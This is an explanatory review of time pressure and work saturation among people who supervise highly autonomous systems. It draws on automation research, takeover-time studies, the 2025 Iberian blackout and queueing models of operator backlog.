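# Time Pressure and Work Saturation among Operators of Highly Autonomous Systems

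## Frontline operators and the work that autonomy leaves them

A frontline operator is a person who supervises or assists a working system in real time and must act when it needs help. Increasingly, that system is highly autonomous, meaning that it performs most of its task without human input and relies on people to handle exceptions. Examples include an airliner on autopilot, a refinery under computer control, a driverless taxi and a software agent. Such systems leave people mostly cognitive work (noticing, diagnosing, deciding, planning and coordinating) rather than physical action. Specialists in human factors, the discipline that fits equipment and jobs to human abilities, have worried about this division of labour for more than forty years, partly because an operator may have little to do for hours and then, within minutes, more work than anyone could manage.

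Barry (2018), in *How long do pilots really spend on autopilot?*, analyzed a year of flight-recorder data from one fleet of Airbus A319s, covering about 14,000 mostly short flights that averaged just under 72 minutes in the air. On 95% of them, the pilots flew by hand for less than 440 seconds, about a tenth of the average flight. Pilots also have work to do while the autopilot is flying. *Does effective gaze behavior lead to enhanced performance* describes their work as a mix of continuous tasks (flying the aircraft), serial tasks (working through a pre-landing checklist) and discrete tasks (answering a controller, changing a radio frequency), with more time spent watching instruments than handling the controls.

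Plant control-room operators watch a chemical works or a power station through screens and alarms. Automatic controllers may handle normal running, leaving operators to manage start-up and abnormal conditions by hand. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) called pure monitoring a very boring but very responsible job, with no chance to acquire the skills the responsibility demands. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

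Remote assistants at the robotaxi company Waymo answer requests for information from the vehicles' software rather than watching any vehicle continuously, and the software may reject their advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles. These figures don't show how busy the assistants are. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a US Senate report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, covers seven companies, none of which would disclose how often its assistants step in.

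A security analyst works from a similar queue. Software scans an organisation's computers and networks for signs of intrusion and raises alerts, many of them triggered by harmless activity. The analyst has to decide which alerts indicate a real intrusion, how far the intruder has got and whom to call. Like the remote assistant, the analyst can leave much of the monitoring to a machine but starts each case without having seen what led up to it, whereas the pilot and the plant operator have had the chance to follow events from the start.

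### Supervisory control

Engineers call the common arrangement supervisory control. The machine runs an inner loop, in which a controller measures the output of a process, compares it with a target and uses the difference to correct the process. An autopilot holding an altitude does this continuously. The person works in a slower outer loop, choosing the altitude, checking that the aircraft keeps to it, changing the target when circumstances change, and taking over when the inner loop fails. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a report on air traffic control, gives the usual reason for keeping a person in this role, which is that no designer can foresee every situation in a complex environment and people adapt better than machines to the unexpected.

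The report reproduces a ten-step scale of supervision by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which runs from a computer that offers no assistance to one that decides everything and ignores the human. The difference between steps five and six matters a good deal under time pressure. At step five the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves, while at step six it allows a limited time for a veto and then goes ahead. If the operator is too busy to respond, the computer therefore acts at step six but not at step five.

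### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge argues that designers who see people as unreliable and inefficient try to remove them from the system, but still leave to the operator whatever they cannot think how to automate. The operator ends up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often with little support. These tasks tend to be hard because designers could specify, and so automate, the predictable parts of the job.

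Automation also deprives operators of practice. An experienced process operator can bring a plant smoothly to a new output level with very few adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and makes the output oscillate. This skill decays without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over. Such an operator must wait to see the effect of each adjustment, cannot easily tell a plant fault from a misjudged correction, and has to make further corrections, which add to the workload. Diagnostic knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Yet operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, and Bainbridge argued that they then need to be more skilled and less loaded than average. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may require the greatest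 investment in operator training.

How much skill people lose is less settled. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, knew of no accident in which investigators had cited lost flying proficiency, but people involved in pilot training told them they could see it. One airline had doubled the en-route training time for first officers who moved from the highly automated L-1011 to command training on the older Boeing 707. *Flying the Needles* (2016) put 126 randomly selected airline pilots through a manual instrument approach and concluded that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills. *I think, therefore I hit*, a study of pilots' brain activity, argues instead that people usually retain motor skills for years, while cognitive skills degrade much faster and need constant refreshing. The two may both be right if precise instrument flying needs recent practice and cruder handling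 does not, but an airline with few simulator hours would want to know which loss is larger.

Accidents also do not settle whether automation erodes manual skill. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* connects Bainbridge's argument with Air France flight 447, which stalled over the Atlantic in 2009 after faulty airspeed readings led the automatic flight system to hand control to the crew. The official report listed the absence of training in manual handling at high altitude among the contributing causes. Strictly, that describes a skill the crew had never been taught, rather than one that automation had eroded. The obvious remedy is more hand flying, but Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade-press report, says that pilots avoid it in service because they fear triggering alerts in the airline's flight-data monitoring.

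Another objection is to seeing the operator as the weak part of the system. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) replies to Bainbridge that her discipline tends to treat variability in human performance as a liability, even though few of its standard solutions would work without people who adapt. Her own text leaves room for this view, since she thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. The practical question is how much a person can adapt in the time an emergency allows.

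### Why capacity is limited

People can combine a demanding task with a well-practised one, such as talking while driving on an empty road, but they mostly have to alternate between two tasks that both require decisions. When experimenters present two signals in quick succession that each require a choice, the response to the second is typically late, as if it had waited for the first to finish. In a control room, this alternation takes place over minutes. Wiener and Curry recount how the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011, approaching Miami on a clear night in December 1972, became preoccupied with a landing-gear light that had failed to come on. The autopilot disengaged and the aircraft began a slow descending spiral. The altimeters worked, an altitude alert chimed, and a radar operator who saw the descent made an ambiguous inquiry, but the crew's attention was on the light, and they flew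 into the ground without having noticed that they had left their altitude.

Common laboratory estimates put the capacity of working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, at about four unrelated items. Experts get round this limit by grouping details into larger patterns, which is partly why an experienced operator can follow a plant that would bewilder a newcomer. But the patterns have to be up to date. Bainbridge used the term "working storage" for what operators carry in mind as they work, which is the results of earlier predictions and decisions about the process that they will use in later ones. Working storage takes time to build. She noted that operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over immediately from an automatic controller acts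 on minimal information, however good the displays are.

Interruptions make this worse. To resume a task, a person has to remember that it was pending, recall where they stopped and check whether the situation has changed since. This takes some seconds, and more if the interruption was long or resembled the original task. An operator who moves among five half-finished diagnoses loses that time at every return. Operators also need time to shift from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose the moment themselves (Ephrath and Young, cited by Bainbridge).

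### Measuring workload

Workload is the share of a person's capacity that current tasks take up. Researchers cannot measure capacity directly, so they rely on four kinds of indirect measure.

The most familiar measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. It is cheap and captures how the work felt. But people complete it after a session, so their ratings blend a bad five minutes with a quiet hour, and knowing the outcome can change how they remember the work.

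In the secondary-task method, the experimenter adds a small extra job, such as pressing a button when a light comes on, and treats slower responses as a sign that the main task leaves less spare capacity. The extra job adds to the operator's load, and people abandon it under real pressure. The measure then cannot distinguish a heavy load from an impossible one.

Researchers can also estimate mental effort from physiological signals, without asking operators questions or giving them an extra task. Heart rate, pupil size and electrical activity at the scalp all respond to mental effort, but also to light, movement and anxiety. *Detecting Pilot's Engagement Using fNIRS Connectivity Features* used near-infrared light to track changes in blood oxygen in the brains of twelve pilots, who each flew four manual and four automated landings in an Airbus A320 simulator. Sessions lasted about an hour,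 and the pilots averaged 24 years old and were qualified for visual flight only, so the results may not apply to a fifty-year-old captain at the end of a night flight.

Lastly, an observer or a computer log can record utilisation, the fraction of time an operator is busy. This is the easiest measure to use in calculations. But it counts only visible activity, so it misses an operator who is sitting still and thinking hard. It also gives a minute of copying numbers the same weight as a minute of diagnosis.

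### Averages and peaks

Any of these measures can mislead when averaged over a shift. Suppose an operator works eight hours, and in one of them the plant has an upset that takes 20 minutes to diagnose and correct. The figures below are invented, but they follow Bainbridge's account of a takeover. In the automated plant, the controllers drop out during the upset, so the operator has to take over the routine work and also needs 15 minutes to work out what state the plant is in.

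| Minutes of work | Manual plant | Automated plant |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work in each of seven quiet hours | 30 | 6 |
| Routine work in the upset hour | 30 | 30 |
| Diagnosing and correcting the upset | 20 | 20 |
| Building a picture of the plant | 0 | 15 |
| Total for the upset hour | 50 (83% of the hour) | 65 (108%) |
| Total for the shift | 260 (54% of the shift) | 107 (22%) |

Automation has cut the average load by more than half, but it has also raised the work in the worst hour to five minutes more than one person can do. If the process is slow, the operator can finish the extra work in the next hour with little harm, but a fast process may not allow that delay.

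This result assumes that the controllers drop out. If they kept running through the upset, the worst hour would contain 6 + 20 + 15 = 41 minutes of work, or 68%, which is less than in the manual plant. Some experimental evidence supports this more favourable case. Bainbridge reports that Ephrath and Young found performance better under manual control with a single loop to manage, but better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. Automation can therefore lower the peak workload as well as the average, provided it keeps working when the load is high.

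### Underload, fatigue and stress

Operators can also perform worse when they have too little to do to stay engaged, a condition called underload. An underloaded operator may miss a signal that a busy operator would see but be unable to get to. Bainbridge, relying on Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments of the 1940s, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) cites a review of military, nuclear, healthcare, air traffic control and lifeguarding work that found performance falling sooner, within 5 to 15 minutes of the start of a task. The effects in the review were large, often above 0.70 on a statistic called partial eta squared. This statistic leaves out variation that other factors explain,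 so Sharpe and colleagues overstate the result when they say that time on task alone explains most of the variation in performance. They also acknowledge that some researchers doubt that laboratory declines carry over directly to working life, where experienced operators can compensate.

Mind wandering may be part of the explanation. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* collects studies in which people's minds wandered from the task 24% to 60% of the time, and more often when the task was easy, long or monotonous. Watching a machine that seldom fails fits that description well. Sharpe and colleagues expect artificial intelligence to spread the problem, since it has radiologists and process operators check the output of software that is usually right instead of searching for faults themselves.

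Fatigue comes from lost sleep or long hours and persists when the tasks stop. A tired operator has less capacity, so the same alarm takes up a larger share of it. Stress is a response to demands that a person sees as threatening or beyond their control, and it can occur even when the workload is light, as when someone is waiting for a medical result. These conditions overlap. An operator at four in the morning may be underloaded and tired, then overloaded, frightened and still tired two minutes after an alarm.

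Bainbridge's paper contains early evidence for two claims that later research has pursued. The first is that fast processes and accumulating events saturate operators, meaning that tasks arrive faster than people can complete them and a backlog grows. She cites a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues in which fast process dynamics were associated with high stress, high workload and poor health. The study shows only a correlation, across jobs that differed in many other ways. The second claim is that information added during such an event can make the saturation worse. This effect is related to what Earl Wiener called clumsy automation, which helps when work is light and adds tasks when it is heavy. For this claim she cites an experiment, reported by Ephrath in 1980, in which performance fell when a computer assisted the operators because they still made the decisions themselves and also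 had to check the computer.

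## Time constants: how fast a process moves and how long people need

Ekkers and colleagues linked fast process dynamics to operators' stress, but testing such a link requires a measure of how fast a process is. Engineers use the time constant, τ (tau), the characteristic time in which a process changes. When an operator turns up the heater in a tank of water, the temperature rises quickly at first, then more slowly as it nears its new value. After a time t, it has completed a fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ) of the change, where e is about 2.72. The change is 63% complete after one time constant, 86% after two and 95% after three. If τ is ten minutes, the operator has to wait half an hour to see nearly the whole effect of one adjustment.

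The tank settles, but a self-reinforcing disturbance grows exponentially. After a time t, it is e^(t/τ) times its starting size, so it grows 2.7-fold in each time constant τ and doubles in about 0.7τ. A chemical reaction that gives off heat can behave this way when its cooling fails, because the heat speeds up the reaction, which then gives off heat faster.

People sometimes also use "fast" to describe delays, deadlines and tempo. A delay is a period in which nothing visible happens, such as the time hot water takes to travel along a pipe to the thermometer. A deadline is the moment after which action no longer helps, and it can be close even in a slow process if the process starts near its limit. Tempo is the rate at which events require a response. An operator with thirty slow tanks may face a high tempo if the tanks go wrong one after another, whereas a pilot may face only one emergency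 in a career, though a very fast one.

### Time available and time required

Time available runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to the deadline. Time required is the time people need to detect the sign, diagnose its cause, decide what to do and do it, plus the time the process takes to respond. Operators can prevent the harm only if the time required is shorter than the time available.

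Suppose that an alarm sounds when a disturbance has used up 5% of the safety margin. To reach 100%, the disturbance must grow twentyfold, which takes τ × ln 20, or almost exactly three time constants. Suppose people need 90 seconds: 10 to notice the alarm, 40 to diagnose it, 15 to decide, 5 to act, and 20 for the process to respond. (These figures are invented.) Since 3τ must exceed 90 seconds, people can intervene in time only if τ exceeds about 30 seconds. If τ is 20 seconds, the process reaches its limit after one minute, while they are still deciding.

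Exponential growth is also easy to underestimate while watching it. After two of the three time constants, the disturbance has used only 37% of the margin, and it uses the remaining 63% during the third.

A more sensitive alarm helps less than one might expect. Halving the threshold to 2.5% adds 0.7τ, which is 14 seconds when τ is 20 seconds and still leaves people 16 seconds short. Noticing late, on the other hand, is expensive:

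| Share of the margin used up when people notice | Time available | Smallest τ that leaves 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0τ | 30 s |
| 20% | 1.6τ | 56 s |
| 50% | 0.7τ | 130 s |
| 80% | 0.2τ | 403 s |

The calculation assumes that τ stays constant. Many real disturbances speed up as they grow, or jump when a component fails, so the table is more useful for comparing cases than for setting an alarm.

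### Measurements from automated driving

Much of the evidence on time required comes from research on cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator, perhaps reading or watching a film. The car then issues a takeover request, often a tone, some seconds before it would reach a stationary vehicle or the end of the lane markings. Researchers call this interval the time budget, which corresponds to the time available. The takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, commonly defined as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed past 10%. This is only part of the time required, because the driver still has to complete the manoeuvre.

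Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 mean takeover times from these studies averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In comparisons within the same study, drivers took an average of 1.33 seconds longer to take over when holding a device, and one second less when they had already done one takeover. They responded 1.41 seconds faster to requests with sound than to purely visual ones, though few studies made that comparison.

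A longer time budget also lengthened takeover times, by 1.35 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing what drivers can do from what they are motivated to do. Drivers who have time use it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat, so a slow takeover may reflect good judgement. The average takeover time is therefore a doubtful measure of how fast people can take over, since it depends partly on how much time they have. Some experiments also found that drivers with a short budget took over quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

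*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) also warns against relying on takeover time alone. On ordinary roads, drivers of partly automated cars often step in without any request, so there is no signal from which to start timing. The paper therefore times the driver's first action relative to the logged moment when the automation disengaged.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a newer review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), compares the simulator results with 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars. The real-car average was only 1.14 seconds, but the manufacturers' drivers were probably professionals paid to watch the road, so the difference doesn't prove that simulators exaggerate takeover times. Experimenters commonly give distracted drivers a budget of 7 seconds. Some of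 the reviewed studies found this too short, and recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues subtracted takeover times from the recommended budgets and calculated an average buffer of 6.00 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds, so the driver's first response would use less than a third of the budget. They also warn against very long budgets, since drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm.

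A time budget set at the mean takeover time would be too short for a large share of drivers, and a few need far longer than the mean. In the review, one group of older drivers, who were reading when the request came in light traffic with no urgent danger, took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed data, half of them would have responded within 4.0 seconds, but 5% would have needed more than 7.8 seconds and 1% more than 10.3. A budget equal to the mean would have been too short for 42% of them, and a 7-second budget for 8%.

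These drivers were in no hurry, and some would have been faster in an emergency, so the 8% may be too high for urgent cases. Other features of the evidence make it too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues point out that the published means leave out participants who never reacted, and that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, which are hard to assess from average times. They found that means and standard deviations rise together, with a correlation of 0.82, so a condition with a slow average probably also has a long tail. Even so, they consider their data unsuitable for setting a general safe budget.

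### One blackout at two speeds

A power grid can go from changing slowly to changing quickly within minutes. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, traced the collapse to rising voltage. Voltage rises when equipment on the grid absorbs too little reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that sustains voltage without delivering energy. Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, and in Spain they did this manually.

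ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) dates the first significant voltage swings to 10:30, two hours before the collapse. The grid then oscillated from 12:03 to 12:08 and again from 12:19 to 12:22, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Following an agreed protocol, Spanish and French operators switched more lines into service and reduced the flow between the two countries, and the oscillations died away. Up to this point the operators were keeping pace with the process, although their measures also raised the voltage, which stayed within the permitted range.

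From 12:32:00 the voltage rose at many points on the grid. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later the grid lost 727 megawatts around Badajoz, and within two more seconds another 928 megawatts across several provinces. These plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss pushed the voltage higher and made more plants disconnect. At 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the first loss, the last link to France stopped carrying power and the system collapsed. No single time constant describes this sequence, because the gaps between losses shrank from 19 seconds to about one.

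The remedies also took time. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) reports that about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and manual switching took too long to bring the spare capacity back. Other measures were slower still. Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025) recounts that the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, asked for lower flows to Portugal, but its Portuguese counterpart would start the reduction at 12:45 at the earliest. The quickest thermal power plant on offer needed about 90 minutes to warm up. To have that plant ready by 12:32, operators would have had to call it at about 11:00, half an hour after the first significant voltage swings but long before anything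 dramatic had happened.

Sources disagree about whether they had reason to call it that morning. Power Magazine, summarising the panel's final report, describes the voltages as mostly within bounds. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) finds that voltages at multiple locations had risen into the emergency range. EPRI is a non-profit research institute, but the review was paid for by Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies with an interest in who was blamed. The two accounts may also be using different limits, since Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kilovolts on lines for which the harmonised European range ends at 420.

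During the last seconds, automatic emergency schemes did disconnect customers as designed, but they were designed mainly for falling frequency, which signals too little generation. Disconnecting customers does not cure high voltage and, according to EPRI, sometimes makes it worse. The response was fast enough for the process but failed because it addressed the wrong problem.

### Time scales in other systems

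The figures for cars and grids cover a range from seconds to hours:

| System | Interval | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car | Takeover request to first deliberate input, average of study means | 2.7 s | Zhang and colleagues |
| Automated car | Takeover request to system limit, as studies recommend | 5 to 15 s | Liang and colleagues |
| Power grid | One complete swing of each oscillation on 28 April (0.63 and 0.21 hertz) | 1.6 s and 4.8 s | ENTSO-E |
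| Power grid | First large loss of generation to collapse | 27 s | ENTSO-E |
| Power grid | First significant voltage swings to collapse | about 2 h | ENTSO-E |
| Thermal power plant | Warm-up before it could support the grid | about 90 min | Insurance Journal |

The figures for other systems are rough orders of magnitude. A nuclear reactor's chain reaction can surge within seconds, so automatic protection shuts it down. The fuel still produces heat after shutdown, at first about 6% of full power. If staff lose normal cooling, they may have tens of minutes to many hours before the fuel overheats. Nuclear designers set minimum times before they will rely on operators to act. In a chemical reactor, as a rule of thumb, the reaction rate roughly doubles with every 10°C rise, so τ gets shorter as the vessel heats up, and a runaway that took hours to become noticeable may finish within minutes.

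In aircraft, the time available depends mostly on height. An airliner falling from 35,000 feet at 10,000 feet a minute reaches the ground in three and a half minutes, while one at 500 feet on a normal approach, descending at 700 feet a minute, has 43 seconds. Attacks on computers vary even more in speed. An intruder who explores a network by hand may need hours or days, but the Slammer worm of January 2003 initially doubled the number of infected machines about every 8.5 seconds. Its τ was therefore about 12 seconds, well below the 30 seconds that people in the worked example needed.

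### Planning, reacting and delayed feedback

People also work differently when they have less time. Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist who studied industrial accidents, distinguished four modes of control in his contextual control model. In the strategic mode, people look far ahead and weigh several goals. In the tactical mode, they follow a known plan or procedure. In the opportunistic mode, they act on whatever is most conspicuous at the moment, and in the scrambled mode, they choose almost at random, as in panic. The mode depends largely on how much time people believe they have, but also on their competence and whether their last action worked.

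A plant operator with half an hour can compare two explanations for falling pressure and test them. With three minutes, the same operator will probably start the procedure that seems to fit, and with twenty seconds may reach for the nearest plausible control. People who stop planning can get caught in a cycle, because they meet more surprises, and handling those leaves even less time to plan. An action that gives them more time, such as reducing the plant's output, may let them work more deliberately again.

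The model is persuasive as a description but hard to test, because an observer infers the mode from the same behaviour it is supposed to explain. It also leaves open how much preparation can help. *Human capability to cope with unexpected events* (Paries and Somvang, 2017), a report for the Swedish nuclear regulator, notes that unexpected events tend to force decisions under time pressure and uncertainty. It adds that heavy training in prescribed responses may leave people more destabilised when a situation doesn't match any of them. If so, practising a procedure saves time in the emergency it was written for but may slow people down in a different one.

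Even people who have time to plan can fail if they see the results of their actions late. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied this with a simulated forest fire. Participants played a fire chief who watched the fire on a screen and sent out firefighting units. The fire kept spreading while they decided. When the experimenters delayed the units' reports, participants controlled the fire markedly worse. They could have compensated by letting the units, which saw the local fire without delay, make more decisions themselves, but they made little use of this option.

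If a disturbance grows exponentially with time constant τ and the display lags by a time d, the true disturbance is e^(d/τ) times as large as the one on the screen. With a lag of one minute and a τ of one hour, the display understates the disturbance by less than 2%. With the same lag and a τ of 30 seconds, the disturbance is more than seven times as large as it appears. A delay that nobody notices in normal running can therefore badly mislead operators in a fast event.

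Operators of the Spanish grid may have faced a problem of this sort. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage control on the morning of the blackout, and the measurements it examined show that voltage reacted very strongly to such actions. Grid operators generally rely on software that recalculates risks on a schedule, such as every 5 or 10 minutes, or when something triggers it. An operator who makes several changes in quick succession can make the later ones before the software has accounted for the earlier ones. It is unknown whether this happened in Spain, because the published investigations EPRI reviewed did not document which tools the control room had or how they performed.

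### The danger in slow processes

People miss slow changes, particularly when they spend long hours monitoring a machine that seldom fails, so slow processes are not necessarily safe to leave to human supervision. A temperature that rises by a tenth of a degree an hour looks normal each time an operator checks it, and an automatic controller may hide the drift by compensating for it until it can adjust no further.

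The time available starts at the first detectable sign, so operators get all of it only if they notice the sign when it appears. A disturbance with a τ of five minutes leaves 15 minutes if someone notices it at 5% of the margin, but only 67 seconds at 80%, which is too little in the example above, where people need 90 seconds. A process ten times as fast would leave 90 seconds if people noticed it at 5%, so a slow process doesn't make up for poor detection.

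Spain's voltage problem also developed slowly. EPRI describes repeated breaches of voltage limits and frequent disconnections before 28 April, and says that the number of voltage-controlling generators scheduled for that day was the lowest of 2025. According to ENTSO-E, one generating unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight, but after assessing the risks in the morning, decided that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day. Switching reactors faster at 12:32 might have slowed the cascade, but the morning decision, which Red Eléctrica had hours to make, helped determine how much margin the grid had when the voltage began to rise.

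## Saturation: when tasks arrive faster than they can be handled

Comparing the time available with the time required assumes that the operator can start at once. Often the operator is already busy, so the new task has to wait. That wait adds to the time required and can be much longer than the task itself.

If tasks arrive at an average rate λ (lambda) and each takes an average time s to handle, a single operator receives an average of λs minutes of work per minute. While λs is below one, the operator can keep up, and λs equals the operator's utilisation, ρ (rho). An operator who receives one task a minute and spends 30 seconds on each is busy half the time. When λs exceeds one, the operator is saturated. Utilisation stays at 100% however heavy the load becomes, and the backlog grows while λs remains above one.

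### Waiting before saturation

Operators have to handle complex problems one at a time, so the others wait in a queue, as Cummings and Mitchell (2008) point out in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. Queues form even when operators have plenty of spare time on average, because tasks arrive at uneven intervals.

The mean wait, W, follows from two relations. A new task finds on average L tasks ahead of it, including the one in progress, and waits for all of them, so W = L·s. The average number of tasks present also equals the arrival rate times the average time each one spends waiting and being handled, so L = λ(W + s). Putting the second relation into the first, and writing ρ for λs, gives W = ρ(W + s), which rearranges to

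W = s·ρ/(1 − ρ)

For tasks that take 30 seconds on average, this gives the following waits. The last column uses a related formula for the spread of waiting times.

| Utilisation | Mean wait | Tasks that wait more than three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 s | 2% |
| 70% | 70 s | 12% |
| 80% | 120 s | 24% |
| 90% | 270 s | 49% |
| 95% | 570 s | 70% |

Raising utilization from 50% to 70% adds 40 seconds to the mean wait, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds five minutes. In the earlier example of a growing disturbance, τ had to exceed 30 seconds for people to intervene in time. If they first have to wait 70 seconds, the mean at 70% utilization, τ must exceed about 53 seconds. If they have to wait 270 seconds, the mean at 90%, it must exceed two minutes.

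The formula assumes that one operator takes tasks in order of arrival, that tasks arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that task lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short tasks and a few long ones. Waits would be half as long if every task took exactly 30 seconds, but longer than calculated if tasks came in clumps, as when many vehicles in a fleet meet the same closed road. The figures are also long-run averages. At 95% utilisation a queue would take many hours to reach its average length, so the 570-second wait applies to a permanently overstretched operator rather than one who is busy for ten minutes.

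Two further assumptions are more doubtful for people. One is that the operator notices each task as soon as it arrives. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, where each participant supervised four drones, delays came mainly from participants losing track of the situation and not realising that a drone needed them. The other is that handling time stays the same however long the queue gets. Anything that lengthens each task, such as more text to read, raises both s and ρ.

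### A ten-minute burst

Most operators of autonomous systems are overstretched only during bursts of tasks, for which simple subtraction works better than the formula. Suppose an operator can clear two tasks a minute and normally receives one. Then something goes wrong, and four tasks arrive every minute for ten minutes. The backlog grows by two a minute and reaches 20. When arrivals return to normal, the operator can reduce the backlog by only one task a minute, so clearing it takes another 20 minutes. A task that arrives at the end of the burst waits ten minutes.

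An average hides the peak here too. In the hour that starts with the burst, the operator spends 45 minutes handling 90 tasks, so logged utilisation would be 75%, even though the operator is behind for half the hour.

Recovery time depends on how busy the operator normally is. If 1.5 tasks a minute arrived in normal running instead of one, the same burst would leave a backlog of 20, but clearing it would take 40 minutes. At 1.8 a minute it would take 100 minutes, so another burst would probably arrive before the operator had recovered. Operators therefore use time that looks idle in a staffing plan to catch up after bursts.

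### Tasks that expire or multiply

The example so far assumes that tasks can wait indefinitely, but many real tasks expire. A drone may pass its target, or a driverless car may leave the junction where it requested advice, before the operator responds. Suppose each task in the burst becomes worthless after two minutes. The queue then stops growing once the wait reaches two minutes, and the operator catches up just four minutes after the burst ends, but 16 of the burst's 40 tasks go unhandled. A short queue can therefore mean either that the operator is keeping up or that tasks are being lost, and the only way to distinguish the two is to count expired tasks.

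The tasks that remain may also be the harder ones. Kellogg Insight's *The Vicious Cycle of Long Wait Times* (2026) describes research by Achal Bassamboo and colleagues on businesses whose customers leave when the wait is too long. In their models, customers who are willing to wait longer also take longer to serve. If the same were true of tasks in a control room, losing some of them would reduce the operator's workload by less than the number lost suggests.

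Other waiting tasks create new ones. For example, a colleague who gets no answer calls again, or a small leak becomes a flood. Suppose each waiting task produces one more every ten minutes on average. A backlog of ten then generates one task a minute, which is exactly the operator's spare capacity in normal running. Once the burst is over, the backlog shrinks if it is below ten and keeps growing if it is above ten. In the burst described above, the backlog passes ten after about four minutes. If the burst ended then, the operator could just about recover. If it lasted ten minutes, the backlog would reach about 34 and keep growing after the burst ended.

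### Rudolph and Repenning's tipping point

A backlog can also sustain itself by slowing the person who has to clear it. *Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) models this process mathematically, starting from the organisational theorist Karl Weick's analysis of the 1977 Tenerife collision, which killed 583 people. Two Boeing 747s had been diverted to Tenerife after a bomb attack closed the airport where they were due to land. The KLM crew then had to deal with limits on their duty hours, a runway too narrow for normal manoeuvres, garbled radio messages and drifting cloud. None of these was especially unusual, but as they accumulated, the crew communicated less clearly and noticed less, until the captain took off without clearance and hit the other 747, which was hidden in the cloud.

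Rudolph and Repenning's model tracks a stock of pending interruptions, which are unexpected events that stop someone from completing what they were doing. New interruptions add to the stock, and each one stays there until someone resolves it correctly. Rudolph and Repenning include only interruptions that people know how to handle, to isolate the effect of quantity from that of novelty. They measure interruptions in mental steps, so an aircraft with a mechanical failure counts for more than a routine arrival.

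People in the model normally resolve 10 interruptions a minute and want to clear all pending interruptions within one minute. Stress is the ratio of the rate they would need to their normal rate, so it is 1 when 10 interruptions are pending and 2 when 20 are. The actual resolution rate follows an inverted U as stress rises. Moderate stress makes people work faster, while high stress makes them slower and more prone to error, because they have more to keep track of and they fixate on one view of the situation.

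For a given arrival rate, there are then two stress levels at which people resolve interruptions as fast as they arrive. The lower level is stable because a few extra interruptions make people speed up and clear them. The higher level is the tipping point, beyond which each extra interruption slows people further, so unresolved interruptions build up and stress rises with them.

Rudolph and Repenning tested the model by raising the arrival rate for one minute. When they doubled it, the simulated group sped up, worked off the backlog and returned to normal. When they raised it by 120%, the resolution rate rose briefly and then fell. At about the seventh minute it dropped below the normal arrival rate, and the backlog then grew without limit. They also varied the arrival rate at random around a mean of ten a minute. In the runs they show, the group coped throughout when the standard deviation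 was one but collapsed shortly after the sixtieth minute when it was two, though the average load was the same. They then ran 1,000 simulations at each of twelve levels of variation, and survival times fell steeply as variation increased. Even at the lowest level, survival times ranged from 78 to 15,000 minutes.

These numbers do not apply to any real crew. Rudolph and Repenning based the model's structure on case studies and psychological research, but they chose the normal rate and the one-minute target themselves, and they do not report fitting the model to measurements of people at work. The inverted U is also an assumption. It goes back to a 1908 experiment by Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, who gave electric shocks to mice running through a maze. Critics doubt that the curve applies in other settings and consider "stress" too vague a term for all the things researchers have used the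 curve to explain. Rudolph and Repenning reply that studies of tasks under severe time pressure tend to support the curve, especially studies that count only correct responses.

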